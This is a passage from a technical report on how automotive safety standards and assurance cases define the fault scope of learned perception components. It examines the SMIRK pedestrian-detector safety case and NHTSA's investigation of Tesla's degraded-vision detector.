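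Zeller applied the method to a small rover that brakes automatically, using ultrasonic sensors to measure distance and a YOLO network to detect pedestrians. The two hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. He found that the cut sets showed where protection was missing and that the shared model helped system engineers and safety experts talk to each other. The study was qualitative, and no method yet existed for assigning a probability to a deficiency. Weather records and road maps can be used to estimate how often low sun occurs, but how often the network fails in those conditions also depends on clothing, distance, background and many other factors.

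He also questioned whether engineers should always treat an insufficiency and its trigger as one event. The example supports his doubt. Drawing N and S separately shows that N matters both when trim and low sun occur together and when trim and fog do, which a single event called "low-sun deficiency" would hide. If the team trains the network to recognise people from 25 per cent of their outline, the detector no longer misses the pedestrian when trim and low sun leave only 30 per cent visible, and it may also cope with trim and fog.

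### A specification for AI and a list of prompts

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 was written mainly for neural networks. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) judged that ISO 26262 did not sufficiently cover the functional insufficiencies of AI components, although ISO 21448 explicitly did. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, now deals with AI directly. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties that developers can use to build a safety argument. ISO can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) with less formal agreement than a full standard needs.

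ISO/PAS 8800 contributes to fault scope mainly by covering output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in one document. An output insufficiency is a wrong result, such as missing a pedestrian or detecting an object that isn't there. A team that follows the specification therefore has to consider hardware errors such as bit flips together with conditions such as low sun that can cause wrong results. The specification also has a chapter on data, as ISO's August 2024 draft shows.

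UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories in the United States, instead uses long lists of prompts to set out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, called these the "Did you think of that?" items in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The standard also covers more than the car's electronics. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes physical damage to sensors and allows that safety may depend on infrastructure and maintenance.

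*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman's unofficial guide from 2021, explains that developers can skip prompts that don't apply to their vehicle. But an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, audits the safety case for completeness, so developers should expect to justify each omission. They could leave out lidar faults because their shuttle has no lidar, for example, but never having seen glare would be a poor reason to leave it out.

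The prompt lists in UL 4600 partly repair a weakness of the tree-shaped assurance case, in which an omitted fault leaves no visible gap. A reviewer can compare the developer's list with the prompts, which other people wrote. The comparison reveals only omitted faults that the prompts cover, and UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to extend them. The standard's influence also depends on how seriously companies take it, since UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes it, notes that companies may use it as guidance rather than as a certification programme. Waymo and Aurora both refer to it in accounts of their safety cases.

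### What can fall between the standards

All three ISO documents are under revision, but the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 seems likely to remain. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026. A working draft of the next ISO 21448, which ISO released for study in July 2026, still excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. The third edition of UL 4600 was still the latest in mid-2026.

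The division works rather well for single causes. ISO 21448 excludes only the faults that ISO 26262 covers, so a cause outside one standard should normally fall under the other. Low sun, which had no proper place in the standards before 2022, now falls under ISO 21448. A carmaker that applied only ISO 26262 to a pedestrian detector would leave out some of the most likely reasons for it to miss a pedestrian.

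Combinations of conditions are handled less well, and the way carmakers buy parts can make them harder to see. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how a supplier can develop a component without knowing the whole car. The supplier documents the triggering conditions it has found, the insufficiencies they expose, and its assumptions about how the carmaker will use the component. The carmaker must then check that these assumptions hold in its vehicle. In the example of the loose trim, the supplier might test low sun and write "assumes an unobstructed lens". The carmaker's hardware team might read in another report that the detector tolerates 35 per cent obstruction, and decide that the car needs no sensor for loose trim. Both documents would be accurate, but the car would still miss the pedestrian at sunset. The carmaker's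 check would catch this only if somebody compared the two documents and asked whether the detector tolerates that much obstruction in low sun.

The standards are only partly to blame for this gap, because engineers working to a single standard could also test one cause at a time. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies of sensor faults had considered combinations "only marginally". But two standards often mean two teams with separate records, so each team can reasonably assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

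Training data raises a separate difficulty because the standards can classify the same cause differently. If an annotator told to draw a box around every pedestrian leaves out people in wheelchairs, the network learns to ignore them. Whether this is a fault or an insufficiency depends on how one classifies training data.

If the data is part of how engineers build the detector, much like source code, the missing boxes are a systematic fault, because the annotator departed from a written instruction, as a programmer might. But the National Academies say that the data specifies the correct functioning of a learned component, and that this specification will always be incomplete. On that view, the network has correctly learned a bad specification, which sounds like an insufficiency. The detector's performance doesn't settle whether the missing boxes are a fault or an insufficiency. If they lower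 its detection rate from 93 to 91 per cent, it still meets a requirement of 90.

Two other causes could produce the same network. The instructions might have told annotators to box only people on foot, so every label is correct and the requirement is at fault. Or the labels and instructions might be good, but the images contain no wheelchairs. An engineer who sees only the car failing to brake for a woman in a wheelchair can't tell which of these happened. The German study had a related problem. Faults in a control algorithm and flaws in the controller's model of the world could both lead to scenarios relevant to ISO 21448, but the study could not separate these possible causes.

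It is most workable to classify the mistake and its result separately. The missing box is a systematic fault in the development process, which can be found by auditing the labels against the instructions. The network's resulting failure to detect wheelchairs is a functional insufficiency, which can be found in a road test with wheelchair users. A developer who does only the audit will miss cases where the network fails to detect wheelchairs even though the labels are correct. If the developer does only the road test, they may repair the detector for wheelchairs but leave the same annotator's other omissions in the data.

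## A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

The automotive standards set out what a safety case should cover, but each developer has to work out how to argue it. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They released the code, the images and the whole argument, and they believe this was the first completely transparent safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. Readers can therefore see how they chose the fault scope and recalculate many of the results.

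### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a driver on country roads by braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver does everything else. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software estimates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep moving as they are. If less than four seconds remain, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. SMIRK always brakes at full power, and only if the detection passes this check and a few simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians in mid-air.

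The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images badly when they are unlike its training data, so SMIRK rejects a detection when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

The operational design domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead and nothing in the air can dirty the sensors. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case for a first version. The case still included 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts.

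A workshop with all the partner organisations identified two categories of hazard. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is in the way (ghost braking), which can also be fatal and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

The top safety requirement is that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both hazards. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the learned component. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports less than four seconds to collision (the "if"), and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data (the "only if").

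### Tests and results

All the images came from the simulator. Eight human figures each moved through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five basic shapes, such as a cube and a cone, each crossed the road in 20 scenarios and stood in for objects that should not trigger the brakes. The developers trained the detector on two men, a woman and a cylinder. Engineers who had not helped develop it then tested it on 208,884 images of new figures and shapes: a woman in business clothes, a boy, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid.

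The table gives the results on these verification images, with Borg and colleagues' percentages. A false positive is a box that overlaps the true one too little, so it can be either a badly drawn box around a real person or a box around a pyramid.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
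| Misses, as a share of images within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the limit in the last row differs from the written requirement. Under that requirement, in 99 per cent of sequences SMIRK may miss a pedestrian in at most one image out of five, so only 1 per cent of sequences may contain two or more misses. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake. If 1 per cent is correct, the detector alone passes easily, but the combination that SMIRK uses fails.

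Borg and colleagues set the pedestrian detector's confidence threshold to keep false positives within the limit on the development images, but the rate on the verification images was twice the limit. The anomaly detector they added worked as intended, rejecting every basic shape and cutting the false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

It also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. This increased the misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About 92 per cent of the extra misses involved the only adult man in the verification data, a road worker, whom a car may well encounter on a country road. The miss rate for him rose from 0.08 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate for the woman barely changed. His work clothes are a likely cause, since none of the people in the training data wore anything similar, but the published results can't rule out other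 causes.

Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show. Borg and colleagues considered this policy acceptable because only one object appears at a time in their operational design domain. But if the anomaly detector rejects the road worker in the first image, SMIRK will not brake for him.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal this problem. The ranges chosen for a pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction, and for the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues selected 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values, added 13 with basic shapes, and repeated the tests with small random changes. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. The road worker appeared in four of them, which made eight trials with the repeats. Even if the anomaly detector had a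 3.8 per cent chance of rejecting him at the start of each trial, there would be about a 73 per cent chance of no rejections in eight trials.

In two of the 25 scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its initial speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. Both tests counted as successes because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake. The learned component met its requirement in both cases, which shows how little a component's safety case can establish about whether pedestrians will be safe.

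SMIRK also has a weakness at the edge of the picture that the averages don't show. The verification data included 1,031 images in which a pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view, and SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 226 of them, or 22 per cent. The detector alone missed 165, the same number as it missed within 50 metres in total, so these are probably the same images. If so, all its misses within 50 metres involved people at the edge of the picture, where a pedestrian who steps out just ahead of the car would first appear.

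### What the case leaves out

Borg and colleagues explain most of their exclusions, though the reasons are of very different kinds.

| Excluded circumstance | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Darkness, bad weather, low sun, dirty sensors | Outside the operational design domain, which they kept minimal to make a complete case possible |
| Other traffic, a second pedestrian, a pedestrian who changes speed or direction | The same |
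| A pedestrian sitting or lying on the road | They did not design SMIRK for this |
| Large animals | They assume the car has another system for these |
| Deliberate attacks | ISO 21448 excludes them |
| Scenarios that the simulator cannot run | They designed SMIRK to operate in the simulator |
| Differences in how people reflect radar | Modelling them was beyond the scope of the project |
| Anomaly detection within 10 metres | The results were unreliable, which they attribute to having few close-range training images |
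| A failed camera, radar or processor | No specific reason |

Restricting the operational design domain is a legitimate way to limit a safety case, and every developer does it to some extent. A real car restricted to daylight would need some way to recognise dusk, just as one restricted from driving in low sun would need to recognise low sun. SMIRK does not need this because it runs in a simulator, where darkness has to be programmed.

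The exclusion of people lying on the road is harder to defend. A man who has collapsed on an empty road on a clear day is a stationary pedestrian, and nothing in the published summary of the operational design domain excludes him. He therefore seems to fall under the robustness requirement that the detector perform as required in every situation within that domain. But another robustness requirement seems to exclude him because it covers only pedestrians in upright poses, and the tests include only upright figures.

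Failed hardware may be missing because the project expected separate work under ISO 26262 to cover it. The argument depends on the assumption that the system's overall safety process, which includes that standard, has correctly defined the requirements for the learned component. One of SMIRK's data requirements nevertheless calls for images that reflect "the effects of identified system failure modes". Borg and colleagues' data-generation log describes people and basic shapes at various speeds, angles and distances, but no images from a failing camera.

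### Where AMLAS decides the fault scope

The SMIRK case takes its structure from AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. The method does not include a ready-made list of faults, so the developers have to produce their own.

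They do part of this when they write the requirements. AMLAS calls for requirements on both performance and robustness. Performance means quantitative results such as classification accuracy. Robustness means the model still works well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Hawkins and colleagues give flooded roads and sensor failure as examples. They suggest looking first for differences within the domain, such as patients' ethnicity, then for effects of the surroundings and sensor limits, and finally for the technology's known failure modes.

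One of SMIRK's four robustness requirements covers every situation in the operational design domain, and the other three concern a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. None mentions a failing sensor. This omission complies with AMLAS, which mentions sensor failure only in non-binding explanatory notes.

AMLAS is stricter at the deployment stage, where developers must keep a log of erroneous behaviour. This log is the closest thing in AMLAS to a fault list. It covers the wrong outputs that developers predict the model may produce and the wrong inputs that it may receive. Hawkins and colleagues name noise and uncertainty in other components, a complex environment and hostile action as possible sources of wrong inputs.

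SMIRK's log has three main entries: the pedestrian detector does worse on partly visible pedestrians and on distant children, and the anomaly detector is unreliable at close range. Borg and colleagues found all three by testing their own networks on images from a working camera in clear weather, so the log can contain only problems that those tests could produce.

AMLAS has a safeguard against this. Its claim G6.6 is that the design of the whole system is robust to the erroneous behaviour in the log. The argument must cover wrong inputs, wrong outputs, and assumptions that may stop being true in operation. In an attached justification, J6.2, the developers explain why they think they have sufficiently identified erroneous behaviours. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a system safety analysis could inform this explanation.

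Without J6.2, a developer could show that a system is "robust" in G6.6's sense by logging a single entry and responding well to it. J6.2 makes the developers defend the fault scope itself, which an ordinary argument over listed faults does not require.

SMIRK's argument includes the corresponding claim, numbered G6.5. Borg and colleagues support it with the anomaly detector, which is supposed to provide both adequate monitoring and an acceptable response, which is to refrain from emergency braking and leave the driver in control. In their written explanation of the deployment argument, they do not mention J6.2 or say why three kinds of erroneous behaviour are enough. I think this is the most important gap in the case, and a reader who checks only whether each claim has evidence beneath it could miss it.

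### Three ways to produce a list

Engineers have several established methods for the analysis J6.2 calls for. The following examples apply three of them to SMIRK's published design and are not part of its safety case.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which Ceccarelli and Secci used for cameras, starts from a system's parts. SMIRK's camera, for instance, could freeze and keep sending an old image of an empty road. The radar would report an object ahead, but the detector would examine the old image, and SMIRK would not brake. Engineers often also rate how easy each failure is to detect, and a frozen image would rate badly because each picture looks normal.

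HAZOP (hazard and operability study) came from the chemical industry, where engineers ask what happens if a pipe carries no flow, too much flow or the wrong substance. It starts from the design's intended behaviour and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than" to each flow. In SMIRK, the flows include the detector's input images and its outputs. "Late", applied to an output, might mean a delay of half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres. "Less", applied to an image, might mean that it shows only the top half of a person behind a crest in the road.

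STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from control actions. SMIRK has essentially one, the command to brake. Engineers ask when it would be unsafe to withhold the command, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for how each could happen, including when no part is broken. For example, a pedestrian walking along the verge might suddenly turn into the road. The radar software, which had assumed he would keep walking straight, would not predict a collision until he was very close.

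The table shows five results from each method.

| FMEA: how can a part fail? | HAZOP: how can the image or the answer deviate? | STPA: when is the brake command unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The radar does not register a pedestrian | *No*: the detector gives no answer | Withheld: SMIRK rejected a real pedestrian earlier and still ignores him |
| The camera repeats an old image | *More*: glare makes the image too bright | Given: SMIRK brakes at full power with a lorry close behind |
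| A bit flips in the detector's weights | *Less*: the image shows only half of a person | Too late: a pedestrian on the verge suddenly turns into the road |
| The anomaly detector stops running | *Late*: the answer arrives half a second late | Too late: a pedestrian runs towards the car from 20 metres away |
| The brake software sends no signal | *Other than*: the detector takes a scarecrow for a person | Stopped too soon: the brakes release when the pedestrian leaves the camera's view |

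The lists overlap more than the table shows. Engineers using STPA could trace a withheld brake command in SMIRK back to the frozen camera and the flipped bit. A HAZOP study could find the frozen camera through "other than", since the image shows something other than the road as it is now. But in both cases they would have to trace the causes through many steps. A team short of time might write "detector misses pedestrian" as the cause and stop, and then nobody would test a flipped exponent bit.

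FMEA has the opposite weakness. When SMIRK keeps ignoring a pedestrian it has rejected once, every part is working as designed, so an engineer who goes through the parts one by one has no particular reason to record the problem. The lorry behind the car is even easier to miss, because none of SMIRK's sensors, images or signals contains any information about it. A HAZOP study of those signals would probably miss it too. It comes up in STPA because the engineer has to ask when braking is harmful.

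Some entries are questions rather than findings. The published control flow describes how SMIRK starts braking but not what it does if the pedestrian then leaves the picture. That behaviour may be safe, but prompting someone to check it is still useful, particularly because SMIRK misses so many people at the edge of the picture.

These lists illustrate how the methods differ, but they can't show which finds more, because a person who writes three lists in a row carries ideas from one to the next. A fair comparison would need separate teams working on the same design without seeing each other's results. It would also need a way to judge how serious each entry is, since ten trivial failures don't matter more than one serious one. But the examples show why a safety case that relies on a single method is limited by where that method starts. With FMEA alone, the SMIRK case would cover hardware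 at length but probably omit the lorry.

All three methods also depend on the diagram or description that the engineers start from. If it leaves out the driver, nobody will ask what the driver does when SMIRK stops working. None of the methods leads directly to the man carrying a mattress in front of a low sun. The word "less" might prompt an engineer to think of a partly hidden outline, but the engineer would still have to come up with the mattress.

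### Correct answers that cause harm

Several of the STPA entries involve a detector that works correctly. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) provides a vocabulary for such cases. A hazard contribution mode is a way a learned component's output can help bring the wider system into a hazardous state. A failure mode may be harmless, but a hazard contribution mode by definition contributes to a hazard, and it can do so even when the output is not a failure.

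Smith and colleagues judge an output against three standards. It is accurate if it is close enough to the truth or to the best possible answer. It is acceptable if it meets the requirement, which may allow some inaccuracy. It is safe if it does not push the system past a safety threshold. An output can meet the first two standards and fail the third. Smith and colleagues also distinguish expected performance, which developers anticipate from their validation work, from unexpected performance, which developers did not anticipate or observe during validation.

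This gives four modes. The examples in the table apply these modes to a detector like SMIRK's, and the last example adapts one from Smith and colleagues.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | The detector correctly finds a pedestrian, and the car brakes so hard that the lorry behind hits it |
| Expected with error | The detector misses a pedestrian, within the 7 per cent of misses that the requirement allows |
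| Unexpected and accurate | The detector correctly finds the driver of an oncoming tractor, and the car makes an emergency stop |
| Unexpected with error | The detector misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background |

The "expected with error" mode includes the misses that any numerical threshold allows. SMIRK limits repeated misses to reduce the risk, since a single missed image delays detection by only a tenth of a second. Whether that limit is 1 or 3 per cent therefore matters even more.

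The tractor shows a different problem. SMIRK's development images contained no vehicles, so the detector never had to learn that a person behind a windscreen is not a pedestrian. It would be correct in detecting a person ahead. The anomaly detector might reject the image, but nobody has tested it on an image of this kind.

Smith and colleagues recommend using the modes alongside FMEA, not as a replacement, and say the classification is not meant to be complete. What counts as unexpected also changes over time. Once an engineer has listed the tractor and tested it, the same behaviour becomes expected. The modes are most useful as a prompt, because an engineer who has filled in only the two "with error" rows can see that half of the table is empty.

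### Mud on the lens

To see how an exclusion affects the argument, suppose mud left by a tractor splashes over the middle of SMIRK's camera lens while a woman is crossing the road 60 metres ahead. Such splashes are ordinary on country roads, and Ceccarelli and Secci include dirt among their 26 camera failures.

The radar still works and indicates that fewer than four seconds remain. The software sends the latest image, a brown smear, to the pedestrian detector, which finds no pedestrian. SMIRK consults the anomaly detector only after a positive detection, so the anomaly detector never checks this image. The car does not brake, and nothing in the published control flow warns the driver that the camera is blocked.

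The top claim of the safety case remains true after this accident, even though the detector failed to protect the woman in the road. The claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain, and the car left that domain when the mud hit the lens. The claims about training and verification also remain true, because the detector did achieve its results on clean images.

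The weakened claims are those about operation. Claim G6.3 is that the requirements continue to hold while SMIRK is in use. It depends on G6.5, that the design is robust to erroneous behaviour, which depends on G6.7, that SMIRK adequately monitors erroneous inputs and outputs. A blocked image is an erroneous input, but SMIRK's monitor cannot detect it when the blockage hides the pedestrian. The monitor also cannot detect any other cause that makes the detector miss someone. The anomaly detector can prevent ghost braking but not a missed pedestrian, and the road worker's results show that it can cause one.

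The accident also weakens the original assessment of the hazard. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, which is reasonable if the driver is watching the road. However, Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to consider automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A driver whose car has braked correctly many times may watch the road less closely, and SMIRK gives her no reason to be more careful when the lens is dirty.

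In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the key assumptions about the system and its environment throughout operation, and to reduce the risk if an assumption fails. In their example, a car with a detector designed for daylight measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. Under this rule, developers who rely on the exclusion "no dirt on the sensors" must detect dirt during operation, so the safety case still has to include dirt as something to monitor.

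Borg and colleagues had an early version of such a monitor. They first gave the anomaly detector the entire image, and it showed promise at detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not distinguish basic shapes from pedestrians, because they made too little difference to the whole image. They therefore switched to the area inside the detector's box, which solved the ghost braking but meant the monitor could no longer detect that the car had left its operational design domain. The obvious fix is to run one check on every whole image and another on each detection.

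The repair would probably catch a splash that covers half the lens, but a small one is harder to catch. At 60 metres, a person fills roughly 8 by 25 pixels in SMIRK's camera, less than 0.1 per cent of the picture. A spot of mud just large enough to hide that person might change the whole image too little for the check to detect, for the same reason that the check could not pick out a cone. Detecting the spot would probably take a monitor designed specifically for blocked lenses, and the developers would then have to decide which kinds of blockage to test it on.

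## Tesla's detector for degraded camera vision

SMIRK could not detect mud on its lens. Tesla has faced a similar problem on public roads since 2021, when it began relying on cameras alone and added software meant to detect when their view is degraded and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether that software works.

Tesla appears to have published no assurance case for this function, so outsiders have to infer its fault scope from NHTSA's records. Those records come from an open investigation in which the agency has alleged a defect but has not concluded that one exists.

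### A warning in place of a second sensor

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" for the camera-only setup and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

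In a post that appears in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article highly critical of Tesla, reports private messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time.

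His argument has some merit. Powell's third computer made a system less reliable because it added its own failures, and a radar that mistakes a bridge for a stopped lorry can make a car brake unnecessarily. But fog and dust have little effect on radar, as Jalopnik points out. Radar also gives a car an independent sign that its cameras are failing when it detects a strong echo from a place where the cameras show empty road.

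Without radar, the case for FSD's safety in poor visibility depends on the claim that either the cameras provide enough information to drive, or the degradation detector detects that they don't and warns the driver in time. This claim fails when degraded vision causes the cameras to miss something and the detector doesn't detect the degradation.

These two failures are unlikely to be independent. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the training data of two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that the detector is a learned component that works from camera images. If so, it has to recognise fog from images degraded by that fog, and it might misclassify sunlit dust as a pale road under a pale sky.

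### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four earlier crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

The agency first described the problem as a failure of FSD's controls "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". By 18 March 2026, when it closed the evaluation, it had narrowed this to the degradation detector failing to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The narrower description excludes a crash in which the car recognises fog and alerts the driver in good time, but drives into a lorry because the driver does nothing. The first description could cover that crash, since FSD may have reacted badly to the fog.

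By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, again with missing or late alerts. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both parts of the either/or claim failed. NHTSA does not say how many additional crashes there were or whether the nine include them.

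The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim even for those three, because an alert that came half a second earlier would count as affecting a crash even if it didn't prevent it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

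Crash reports leave out drivers who get the alert, take over and drive home, so the updated detector may recognise more than a third of dangerous conditions. If it gave a timely warning in 97 of every 100 dangerous encounters, most of the crashes would still come from the other three, and an investigator who looked only at crashes would think the detector hardly ever worked.

Estimating the detector's coverage requires counting every time the cameras were too degraded for safe driving. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare. Human drivers also crash in fog, and NHTSA's summaries do not compare FSD with them. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting.

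NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. It extends the concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six recent incidents for analysis.

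### How far the car travels before anyone brakes

A detector that recognises fog correctly is still useless if its warning comes too late, so the safety claim has to cover timing. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published measured times, so the times below are assumptions.

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres per second. Suppose it enters a fog bank in which people and cameras can see 100 metres, and a broken-down car is standing 100 metres inside. The detector takes 2 seconds to recognise the fog and the software takes another 0.5 seconds to issue an alert. The driver, who was adjusting the radio, needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. Before the brakes come on, the car travels

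27.8 × (2 + 0.5 + 2.5) = 139 metres.

The car hits the broken-down vehicle after 3.6 seconds, 1.1 seconds after the alert. The logs would show that the detector picked up the fog and that the driver received a warning. They would also match NHTSA's description of an alert immediately before the crash.

Braking takes up more road. If v is the speed, b the deceleration, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ the times for detection, alert and reaction, the car stops after

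v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/(2b).

With firm braking at 6 m/s², the second term is 64 metres and the total is 203 metres. Whether the warning prevents a collision in the same fog therefore depends on where the other car broke down. It would have prevented this one if that car had been more than 203 metres inside the fog.

The next table varies the arrangement, with the obstacle again at 100 metres.

| Arrangement | Distance before braking | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
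|---|---|---|
| Driver relies on the alert; detection takes 2 s | 139 m | 100 km/h |
| Driver relies on the alert; detection is instant | 83 m | 86 km/h |
| Driver watches the road and brakes 1.5 s after the obstacle appears | 42 m | 30 km/h |
| Car brakes by itself; detection takes 2 s | 56 m | 56 km/h |
| Car brakes by itself; detection takes 1 s | 28 m | Stops in time |

Even a perfect detector hardly helps a driver who waits for the alert, because the car travels 83 metres during the alert and the driver's reaction. An attentive driver does much better, even without an alert. The alert matters most when drivers are not paying the attention that Tesla's instructions call for.

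Automatic braking looks best in the table, but a car that brakes hard at the edge of every fog bank endangers whoever is behind it. Slowing down earlier is a gentler alternative. At about 57 km/h, a car could stop within the 100 metres with the original five-second delay.

Making the detector faster or more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerous in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95 per cent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in eleven is genuine, so drivers would soon learn to ignore the detector.

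In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, though too many false alarms could explain the change. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affects safety. A silent yellow message can warn only a driver who looks at the screen, so the change could add several seconds to the reaction time in the example.

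### The regulator's questions about fault scope

The July 2026 letter contains 24 numbered requests. In item 7, NHTSA asks for four groups of conditions for each sensing strategy that Tesla has used since 2020. This request would be a good template for stating the fault scope of any detector of degraded input.

| Item | Conditions that Tesla must describe | What a safety argument would need for them |
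|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Those that may reduce the system's ability to detect and project a path | Reasons to think the list is complete |
| 7(b) | Those that it recognises while staying engaged | Evidence that it still drives safely |
| 7(c) | Those that it recognises and that make it hand over control | Evidence that the driver has enough time |
| 7(d) | Those that it cannot recognise | Some other protection |

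The answers can be checked against each other, because every condition listed under 7(a) should appear again under at least one of the other three. Any condition that doesn't is a gap. Some will appear more than once. For example, FSD might continue through thin fog but hand over in thick fog. NHTSA wants the measurements that separate the two responses in these cases. Gradually thickening fog makes such a boundary hard to apply, since the car may be deep inside the fog before the detector reacts.

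Under 7(c), Tesla must also report four intervals: from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from recognition to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. The second and third both start at recognition, so adding all four would count some seconds twice. The driver's delay is the first interval plus the third plus her reaction time. Item 21 requests Tesla's research on driver reaction time. NHTSA also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers at or before the handover, which made a large difference in the fog example. It does not say how many seconds of warning would be enough.

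Item 7(d) requires Tesla to list the conditions that it knows its detector misses. An ordinary fault list has no place for these, because it records what the developers tested. A useful answer might be "dust lit from behind by a low sun". Tesla would then need another protection, such as a lower speed on dusty roads late in the day. Tesla can only report conditions that it has discovered, so an answer of "none" might mean that it had not looked very hard.

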